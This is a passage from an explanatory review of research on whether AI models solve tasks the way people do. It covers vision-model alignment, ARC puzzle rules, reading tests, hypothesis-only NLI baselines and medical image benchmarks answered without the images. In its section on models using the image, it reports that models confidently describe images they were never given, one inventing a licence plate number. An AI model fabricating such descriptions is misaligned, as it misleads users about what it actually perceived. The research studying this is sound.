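C is the computing power in units of 10¹³ operations. As C grows, the match with behaviour keeps rising towards 1, and it closely tracked accuracy on the training task. The match with brain recordings levels off at 0.48 but doesn't fall.

Agreement with human behaviour rises slowly, though. On the first curve, doubling the computing power shrinks the remaining gap by only about 4%, and halving the gap takes roughly 100,000 times as much computing power. Gokce and Schrimpf warn that the curves may not hold outside the range they tested, so the prediction of near-perfect human-like behaviour is uncertain.

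These results do not necessarily contradict the decline. Gokce and Schrimpf trained their networks mainly on all or part of ImageNet or a similar collection, EcoSet. The models in the 2025 analysis came from many developers, and some were trained on far larger collections of web images. The fit could level off when training methods stay fixed, but fall when developers change them to gain accuracy.

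*Alignment between Brains and AI* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.53 between ImageNet accuracy and the match with brain recordings across 594 vision models. The relationship held for both small and large models. But an overall correlation can be positive even if the match falls among the most accurate models, as long as it rises with accuracy among enough of the weaker ones. An earlier study found a correlation of 0.92 across all its models, but a weaker link among the best. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) likewise describes Brain-Score results as rising with accuracy and then levelling off, and calls for measures that do not depend on accuracy.

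The measures may also be too easy to score well on. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (2026) points out that very different models have reached similar scores, which raises doubts about whether the scores can distinguish more brain-like models from less brain-like ones. A linear formula can use any information in a network that helps to predict the neurons, even information the network doesn't use to name the object. A good fit is therefore weak evidence that a model uses the same features as an animal to reach its answers.

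### Robust models and human categories

Adversarial training makes models rely mainly on features that people can see. If models differed from people only because they use features people cannot see, this training should remove most of the differences. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, using pictures on which adversarially trained models disagree.

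They took two adversarially trained models at a time and assigned each a different category, such as "lion" for one and "garbage truck" for the other. A search algorithm then adjusted the inputs of an image generator to minimise

−log p₁(lion) − log p₂(garbage truck)

where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that the two models give to their assigned categories. The sum approaches zero only when both models are confident. With four models and eight categories, the team made 1,008 pictures. Sixty people took part, and ten judged each picture, choosing between the two categories with no time limit.

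The four models agreed with people on 48.6% to 51.3% of the judgements about pictures designed to make each of them disagree with another model, which is no better than guessing. The majority answer of the other participants matched a person's answer 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. The models did no better on pictures that all ten people had classified the same way.

This result is less striking than it looks, because the two models being compared always give opposite answers. Every human answer matches exactly one of them, so the average for the four models has to be about 50%. One model could still have done much better than the others, but none did. Reznik and colleagues confirmed in a simulation that a model with human categories would have reached at least 85.5%.

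The team therefore also tested 17 other adversarially trained models that had not been used to make the pictures. These models agreed with people on 60.7% to 73.2% of the judgements, against a human ceiling of about 86% to 88%. That ceiling compares each person with the majority. When individuals were compared directly, two people agreed 81.3% of the time on average, a model and a person 67.3%, and two models 67.2%. The models therefore did not share a non-human way of sorting the pictures.

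The pictures probably put these models at some disadvantage, since the team had chosen them to make models with similar training disagree, but people found most of the pictures fairly clear. Making models less sensitive to tiny changes evidently did not give them human categories. One reason is that adversarial training only controls a model's answers for images very close to its training photographs. It teaches the model that a lion with slightly altered pixels is still a lion, but not where people would draw the line between a strange lion and a strange truck.

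Adversarial training may still help. In earlier experiments with simpler images, designed to make robust and ordinary models disagree, people tended to agree with the robust model. Reznik and colleagues did not test ordinary models on their new pictures, so they cannot say how ordinary models would have compared. The four models were also still vulnerable to attack, and a strong one lowered their accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs from 71.0–79.7% to 42.2–62.3%.

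Among the 17 models, agreement with people did not correlate significantly with size, accuracy or robustness. With so few models, a moderate correlation could easily fail to reach significance.

### Why these curves do not isolate accuracy

More accurate models tend to be newer, larger and trained on more data, often with a different objective. Any of these differences could change how well a model matches people. Suppose three older networks have accuracies of 70%, 75% and 80% and score 40%, 42% and 44% on matching people's importance maps. Three newer networks, trained by another method, have accuracies of 82%, 86% and 90% and match scores of 30%, 32% and 34%. Within each group, the more accurate networks match people better. Across all six, the correlation between accuracy and match score is −0.62, because the newer training method lowers the match by more than accuracy raises it.

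The models are not independent of one another either. Many are larger or smaller versions of the same design, trained on the same photographs, so a hundred models may provide far fewer than a hundred independent pieces of evidence. A very small p-value for a correlation across hundreds of models can therefore be misleading.

The way researchers draw the curves can also exaggerate a decline. Fel and colleagues, and Linsley and colleagues in 2023, highlight a frontier of models that no other model beats on both accuracy and human likeness. Such a frontier slopes downward even if accuracy and human likeness are unrelated. By definition, every model more accurate than the best-matching one also matches people less well. The size of the drop is better evidence of a decline, and the match with people's maps falls substantially, from 38% to 22%.

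Controlled training removes some of these problems. Gokce and Schrimpf separated the effects of data and parameter count, and found that extra data improved the match more. Muttenthaler and colleagues compared models that differed in one factor, and showed that a design change can raise accuracy without changing the match with people's similarity judgements. The neural harmonizer raised both accuracy and the match with the image regions people marked.

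No experiment can change a model's accuracy alone, because a researcher has to change something else to raise it. The effect on human likeness depends on whether that change leads the model to identify terriers by their ears or by the kennel walls behind them.

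## Text, puzzles and questions with the input removed

A network that labels photographs outputs labels without reasons, so researchers have to infer which features it uses from altered images and importance maps. They can also have a language model write out the rule behind its answer, or delete part of a written question and see whether the model still answers it. These methods, along with new test sets like the one built for ImageNet, show whether the findings about photographs hold for other tasks.

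### The rules behind solved puzzles

In the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), the solver infers a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. François Chollet, who created ARC, meant it to test ideas that people have from early in life, such as objects, counting and simple geometry. Models usually receive the grids as text, with an arbitrary digit from 0 to 9 for each colour, such as 2 for red and 8 for cyan.

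In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) checked whether models solve such puzzles by the rules the designers intended. They used ConceptARC, a set of 480 simpler puzzles about 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside". OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 each had to return a finished grid and a rule in plain words. The human answers came from an earlier study, in which people recruited online saw the puzzles as pictures, drew their grids and wrote down their rules.

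The team sorted the rules into three groups. An intended rule expresses the designers' idea, an unintended rule fits all the examples but relies on something else, and an incorrect rule does not fit the examples. One member graded each rule, another reviewed the grade, and the team discussed any disagreement. When four members independently graded 192 rules, pairs of graders agreed on an average of 84.8% of them (a kappa of 0.70), so the grades are fairly reliable but involve some judgement.

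In one puzzle, each grid is a row of coloured squares and the answer is the colour in the middle. A person and o3 both gave that rule. Claude's rule was to find the numbers that occur least often, sort them, and return the second smallest, or the only one if there is just one. The invented rows in the table show how both rules can fit the same examples.

| Row of colours | As digits | Middle colour | Answer by Claude's rule |
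|---|---|---|---|
| Example 1: red, grey, cyan | 2 5 8 | grey | grey |
| Example 2: yellow, yellow, orange, yellow, yellow | 4 4 7 4 4 | orange | orange |
| Test row: blue, green, magenta | 1 3 6 | green | green |
| Different test row: cyan, red, grey | 8 2 5 | red | grey |

The rules give different answers only in the last row, where the colours are no longer in the order of their digits. In the real puzzle, Claude's rule produced the right grid, so the benchmark counted the puzzle as solved. The order of the digits is specific to the dataset, like the breeder's kennel wall.

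The next table shows how often each kind of rule accompanied a correct answer. The models received the grids as text and could run Python code.

| | Puzzles solved | Intended rule | Unintended rule | Incorrect rule | Rule missing or unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 73.0% | 74.0% | 3.2% | 4.1% | 18.8% |
| o3 | 75.6% | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% | 0% |
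| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 1.1% |

The model o3 solved slightly more puzzles than people did, but 27% of its right answers came with an unintended or incorrect rule. For people the figure was about 7%, or 9% excluding the rules that the team could not classify. Those unclassified rules weaken the comparison, because the human figure would be 26% if all of them were unintended or incorrect. That seems unlikely, since few of the classifiable rules were, but the true gap could be much smaller than 27% against 7%.

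If a puzzle counts as solved only when both the grid and the rule are as intended, o3 drops from 75.6% to 55%. People drop from 73% to between 54% and 68%, depending on what the unclassified rules were, so o3's lead disappears or becomes negligible.

### What unintended rules cost

An unintended rule fits the examples, but it often failed on the test grid. The published percentages imply that o3 produced an intended rule for 275 puzzles and solved 264 of them (96%). It produced an unintended rule for 137 and solved 76 (55%). Gemini's figures were 95% and 54%. In one failure, the right answer was to remove the top and bottom objects from a grid. Gemini's rule was to sort the objects by size, break ties by the digit for their colour, and remove the first two, which fitted the examples but gave the wrong test grid.

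The test grid thus differs slightly in distribution from the examples, and rules based on accidental features tend to fail on it. Some of the difference may instead arise because models use unintended rules mainly on puzzles that are hard for them anyway.

Nobody can make the same calculation for people, because the earlier study kept their rules only for the puzzles they solved. But people do make systematic mistakes on ARC. Ahn, Do and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Human Behavior During Abstract Rule Inference and Problem Solving*, gave 75 puzzles from the easier half of ARC to 260 people, who had up to three attempts at each. The 40 people who worked under supervision solved about 90%, and the 220 who took part online solved about 80%. People who were wrong often submitted the same grid as others, which suggests they had misread the examples in the same way. If the same is true of ConceptARC,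 people also form plausible but unintended rules there, and the audit missed most of those rules.

These shared wrong grids would let researchers check whether a model's wrong answers match people's, as they have done with silhouettes, but Ahn and colleagues tested only people. The nearest evidence in the audit is from Beger and colleagues, who found no significant correlation between how hard the 16 concepts were for people and for models. In the text version, o3 solved 80% of the counting puzzles and people solved 61%, but on puzzles that involve removing stray marks from a picture, o3 solved 47% and people 89%. Part of this difference comes from the size of the answer, since counting puzzles usually need only a short row of squares, whereas cleaning up a picture requires copying a large grid without a mistake.

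### Text against pictures

In the comparison so far, people saw pictures while models received digits. People might also have used the order of the digits if they had seen it, and Beger and colleagues acknowledge that no one has tested this. They point out that others had taken high scores on the text version as evidence of human-like abstraction.

With pictures as input, accuracy fell to 29.2% for o3, 6.9% for Claude and 5.8% for Gemini, all far below the human 73%. o3 therefore scores above people on ConceptARC only when its input is in a different format from what people saw.

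The models were better at finding rules than their low scores suggest. With pictures, o3 stated the intended rule for 40.0% of the puzzles, Gemini for 23.5% and Claude for 14.4%. They often misjudged the grid's size or put an object in slightly the wrong place, so their answers were wrong even when their rule was right. A benchmark score can therefore also understate how much a model agrees with people.

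The picture version partly answers the objection about digits. o3 still gave an unintended or incorrect rule for 30% of the roughly 140 picture puzzles it solved. The test is imperfect because o3 could use Python to turn the picture back into numbers and had to write its answer as digits.

### Whether the stated rule is the rule used

A model might find the answer one way and describe another, so Beger and colleagues compared each rule with the grid that accompanied it. In the text version, the two matched in 92% to 98% of cases. But when several rules give the same grid, a match is weak evidence that the model used the one it described. In the invented test row of blue, green and magenta, "green" is consistent with both rules.

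Wrong answers are more informative here. In 61 puzzles, o3 stated an unintended rule and returned a wrong grid. Its rule and grid disagreed in only about nine cases across all the puzzles, so at least 50 of those 61 wrong grids matched the unintended rule. If o3 had used the intended rule but described it badly, most of those grids would have been right. So the stated rules seem to be a reasonable guide to what o3 did, at least in these cases.

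The audit is better evidence of a model's general tendencies than of how it solves a particular puzzle. When the team ran 48 of the puzzles three times without Python, all three runs produced the same kind of rule in only 54% to 56% of cases, though the overall proportions were much more stable.

Changing the digits tests whether a model uses them, without relying on stated rules. In a preliminary experiment, the same team replaced each digit with a symbol, such as an ampersand for 2, and gave the puzzles to GPT-5.2, a later OpenAI model. On the original ARC, accuracy over two runs fell from 77.2% and 80.8% to 63.2% and 67.1%. On ARC-AGI-2, a harder successor, it fell from 22.5% and 23.5% to 16.8% and 13.5%. The team concludes that the model had overfitted to the usual digits. That is plausible, but unfamiliar symbols may also be harder for a language model to process. Shuffling which digit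 stands for which colour would keep the familiar format and remove only the accidental order.

Scores have risen since then. In *GPT-5.6 Series* (July 2026), the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC competitions, lists a score of 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2, where people averaged 60% at launch. The score is based on the finished grids, not the rules that produced them. The audited models date from 2025, and the findings may not apply to a much stronger model. Repeating the experiment with shuffled digits would be a simple way to find out.

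### New questions for a reading test

New test sets for reading give much the same result as those for photographs. SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, consists of passages from Wikipedia and questions that crowd workers wrote about them. The answer to each question is a stretch of words from the passage. The usual score is F1, which gives partial credit for overlapping words:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

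P is the share of words in the given answer that also appear in the key, and R is the share of words in the key that also appear in the given answer. If the key is "baseball" and the given answer is "baseball team", P is 1/2, R is 1 and F1 is 0.67. If a question has several accepted answers, the best match counts.

A year before their study of accuracy on the line, Miller, Krauth and colleagues at Berkeley repeated the procedure that had produced SQuAD to build four new test sets (*The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, 2020). One set used new Wikipedia passages, and the others used *New York Times* articles, Reddit posts and Amazon reviews of household goods. Each set has roughly 8,000 to 10,000 questions. The group ran more than 100 existing models on them. The paper's student and postdoc authors also answered about 1,000 questions from each new set and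 from SQuAD, after practising on 500 questions with the answer key available.

| F1 score | SQuAD | New Wikipedia passages | Amazon reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 95.1 | 92.4 | 92.1 |
| XLNet | 95.1 | 92.3 | 81.7 |
| XLNet-123 | 94.9 | 92.2 | 85.7 |
| BERT-Large | 92.7 | 90.8 | 80.8 |
| BiDAF | 77.2 | 76.5 | 56.2 |

XLNet, the best model on SQuAD, tied with people on the original test and again on the new Wikipedia passages, where both scored about 2.7 points lower. On ImageNetV2, by contrast, models lost much more than people, even though the photographs came from the same website as the originals. On the reading test, a gap appeared only when the source of the text changed. XLNet scored 10.6 points lower on the Amazon reviews than on the new Wikipedia passages, while people scored 0.3 points lower.

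On average, the models lost 3.8 points on the newspaper articles, 14.0 on Reddit and 17.4 on Amazon, while people lost 0.1, 2.9 and 3.0. As with photographs, the models lay close to a straight line and the people well above it, and models with better SQuAD scores still generally did better on every new set. XLNet was an exception on the newspaper articles, where it lost nearly ten points, far more than models with similar SQuAD scores. The team could not explain this by differences in how the texts encode punctuation.

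The drop in the models' scores on Amazon does not seem to come from harder questions. In samples that the team examined by hand, 18.8% of the Amazon questions needed general knowledge to connect their wording with that of the passage, compared with 8.3% in SQuAD. But adjusting the models' scores for such differences removed almost none of the drop, and human scores stayed steady. Some models trained on five further question sets did better. The best of them, Delphi, scored higher on Reddit and Amazon than any model trained only on SQuAD, but still lower than people.

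The people in this comparison had designed the study, as in the comparison on ImageNetV2, and were unusually well prepared. That may have inflated their absolute scores, but it does not obviously explain why the scores held steady when the source changed. The models are all from 2020 or earlier. Later language models have been trained on so much web text that Amazon reviews are hardly a new kind of text for them, and their training data may also include the test questions.

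The result also bears on earlier claims that models had beaten people at reading. SQuAD's original human baseline came from crowd workers who had no practice or feedback. The authors who practised scored significantly higher, which turned XLNet's apparent lead over people into a tie without any change to the questions. In *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, Tedeschi and colleagues question claims of superhuman performance on both SQuAD and SuperGLUE.

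### Sentence pairs with half missing

A researcher can remove something that should be essential for answering a question, instead of changing the question itself. If a model still does well, what remains must contain clues to the answer.

In natural language inference, a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether, given the premise, the hypothesis is definitely true (entailment), might be true (neutral) or is definitely false (contradiction). The hypothesis alone should not be enough to decide, because a sentence such as "The dog is asleep" follows from some premises and contradicts others.

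Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple classifier that saw only the hypothesis, as a collection of single words and pairs of adjacent words. On SNLI, the best-known dataset of this kind, it was right 67.0% of the time, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. On MultiNLI, a more varied dataset, it reached about 53%, compared with 35%.

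The clues came from how people wrote the sentences. Crowd workers saw a photograph's caption and had to write one hypothesis for each label, and they took shortcuts. For a caption about a woman selling bamboo sticks, one worker made a contradiction by adding "not" and a neutral sentence by adding that she wanted to provide for her family. Words such as "nobody" and "no" therefore became signs of contradiction. So did "cat", probably because many captions described dogs. Long sentences tended to be neutral. The example in the workers' instructions may have encouraged some of these habits. Its entailed sentence replaced "dogs" with "animals" and the field with "outdoors", and both replacements became signs of entailment.

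Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) also found the problem in other datasets. In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, they trained a neural network on only the hypotheses from ten datasets. On six of them, it was more accurate than always guessing the most common label, with 69.0% on SNLI. On one dataset it scored 86.6%, above the best published result of 80.6% for a model given both sentences. On the remaining four datasets, it did no better than guessing the most common label, so such clues are common but not inevitable.

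These tests show what a model could do without the premise, but not what it does when it has one. To study that, Gururangan and colleagues split SNLI's test questions by whether their classifier had answered them correctly from the hypothesis alone. The best of three ordinary models, which read both sentences, scored 93.4% on the questions the classifier got right and 72.7% on the rest. The researchers conclude that such models rely heavily on the clues. But 72.7% is far above chance for questions where the clues are missing or misleading, so the model must have used the premise too. The questions the classifier got wrong may also include more that people find hard, but the study has no human scores to check this.

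The clues do not make any label wrong, so people reviewing a model's answers on SNLI would not be able to tell whether it had compared the sentences or only used the word "not".

### A chest X-ray test without the X-rays

*ReXVQA* (2025) presents a benchmark with about 696,000 multiple-choice questions on 160,000 chest X-ray studies. On 200 sampled cases, the model MedGemma was right 83.84% of the time and the best of three radiology residents 77.27%. *ReXVQA* describes this as a milestone at which AI exceeded expert performance, but the margin was about 13 questions and the experts were doctors still in training. The residents agreed strongly with one another but less consistently with the models, so a higher score again did not bring closer agreement.

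A model can beat radiologists on a benchmark of X-ray questions without seeing an X-ray. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) trained a small text-only language model on 100,000 of the benchmark's public questions and answers. On the held-out test questions, it outperformed all the leading image models they tested and beat the radiologists' average by more than 10%. The model was released about nine months before the benchmark, so its original training data is unlikely to have included the questions. It must have learned patterns in the wording of the questions and answer options.

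This is the clearest case of a score above the human level that involved no human-like judgement of the input. MedGemma and other image models did not necessarily reach their scores in the same way, but the benchmark cannot show whether they did.

The text-only model also wrote explanations, some of which Asadi and colleagues could not distinguish from the reference explanations. So a convincing account of an X-ray is no evidence that a model looked at one. The ARC audit is more reliable, because a stated rule makes a definite prediction about the grid.

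### Leading models without the image

The text-only model was trained specifically for the benchmark, but general models also answer many medical image questions without the image. Asadi and colleagues removed the images from several benchmarks without otherwise changing the prompts or telling the models that an image was missing. The table shows accuracy on MicroVQA (1,042 questions about microscope images) and MedXpertQA-MM (2,000 questions at the level of a medical specialist). Guessing among five options would give 20%.

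| | MicroVQA, no image | MicroVQA, with image | MedXpertQA-MM, no image | MedXpertQA-MM, with image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 43.8% | 61.5% | 43.9% | 65.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9% | 63.5% | 49.2% | 65.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 32.1% | 68.8% | 37.9% | 77.8% |

The team states that, on every benchmark, each model's accuracy without images was greater than its gain from adding them. By the team's own counts, this is not true of Gemini 3 Pro, which gained 36.7 points from the images on MicroVQA and 39.9 on MedXpertQA-MM. It was the most accurate of the three models with images and the least accurate without them, so in this small group the highest-scoring model also made the most use of the images.

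Across six benchmarks, including three that are not medical, the models kept an average of 70% to 80% of their accuracy without the images. This figure includes lucky guesses. One of the benchmarks has only yes/no questions, so a model that scored 75% on it with images and guessed at random without them would still keep 67% of its accuracy.

Some of the remaining accuracy is also legitimate, because a question may describe a patient's age, symptoms and history, which a doctor would use too. *The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI* (2025) reports a stricter test with 175 questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine* that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the image. With images, GPT-5 scored 66.3% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 67.4%. Without them, models still scored well above the 20% expected from guessing, perhaps because they knew which diagnoses are common or had seen the published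 cases. The exception was GPT-4o, which scored only 3.4% because it usually declined to answer. This was the lowest score, although a doctor who had not received the scan should also decline.

*MedQA-MM* (2026) separates the sources of information further, by giving models only the answer options and then adding the question, the image or both.

| | Options only | Options and question | Options and image | Everything |
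|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 27B | 31.4% | 56.6% | 47.9% | 68.0% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 29.4% | 50.7% | 41.5% | 58.3% |
| MedGemma 27B | 18.6% | 43.9% | 32.2% | 48.0% |

When the question was included, adding the image raised accuracy by 11 points for the largest Qwen model in the table and only 4 for MedGemma. When the question was missing, the image raised the models' accuracy by 12 to 17 points, so the text and the image evidently carry much of the same information. A doctor might show a similar pattern, since a good case history often suggests what the scan will show. A separate model that never saw an image scored 53.75%, higher than MedGemma with the full input.

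### Which models use the image

Replacing an image with an irrelevant one can show whether a particular model depends on the original. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) reports tests that replaced every chest X-ray with the same photograph of a cat. Mistral-Small-4-119B kept 87.1% of its correct answers and LLaVA-Med-7B kept all of them, so those answers had depended little or not at all on the X-rays. For 1,562 of the questions, Gemma-4-26B replied that it could not answer because there was no chest.

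When other models answered a question about whether a finding was present, they always said "No". They kept 25% to 41% of their correct answers, the ones where "No" was also right for the missing X-ray. This is hardly a shortcut, since "No" is the correct answer to a question about pneumonia when the image is a photograph of a cat. Counting retained answers without checking what they were would overstate how much these models depend on text.

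Models often answer questions about a missing image as if they could see it. Asadi and colleagues asked leading models 200 questions about images that were never supplied, and on average the models confidently described the images more than 60% of the time. One gave the number on a car's licence plate. The team also found that GPT-5.1 answered benchmark questions less accurately when it was told that the image was missing and asked to guess. On a general benchmark with 30 subjects, it did better without these instructions in 23 subjects and worse in five. Researchers who look for flawed questions by asking a model to guess may therefore miss some.

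The team suggests that a model works differently when it proceeds as though it had an image. *Mirage Probes* (2026) offers some support from the internal activity of two open models, where a simple linear classifier could pick out answers produced this way. The results were consistent with two separate causes. Sometimes a model seems to answer from patterns in the text, and sometimes it behaves as if it had visual content that nobody supplied. Removing clues from the questions would help only with the first cause.

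Asadi and colleagues propose cleaning existing benchmarks by deleting every question that any of the compared models answers correctly without the image. This left about a quarter of the questions in three benchmarks, and GPT-5.1's accuracy on MicroVQA fell from 61.5% to 15.4%. That is below the 20% expected from guessing, so it cannot be a fair measure of how well the model interprets images. The procedure also deletes questions that a model got right by luck, and it keeps questions where the text points to a wrong answer or the answer key is wrong. The team therefore recommends the cleaned scores only for comparing the models used in the cleaning. Even then, a person's score on the remaining questions would show how much of the drop comes from the questions being harder.
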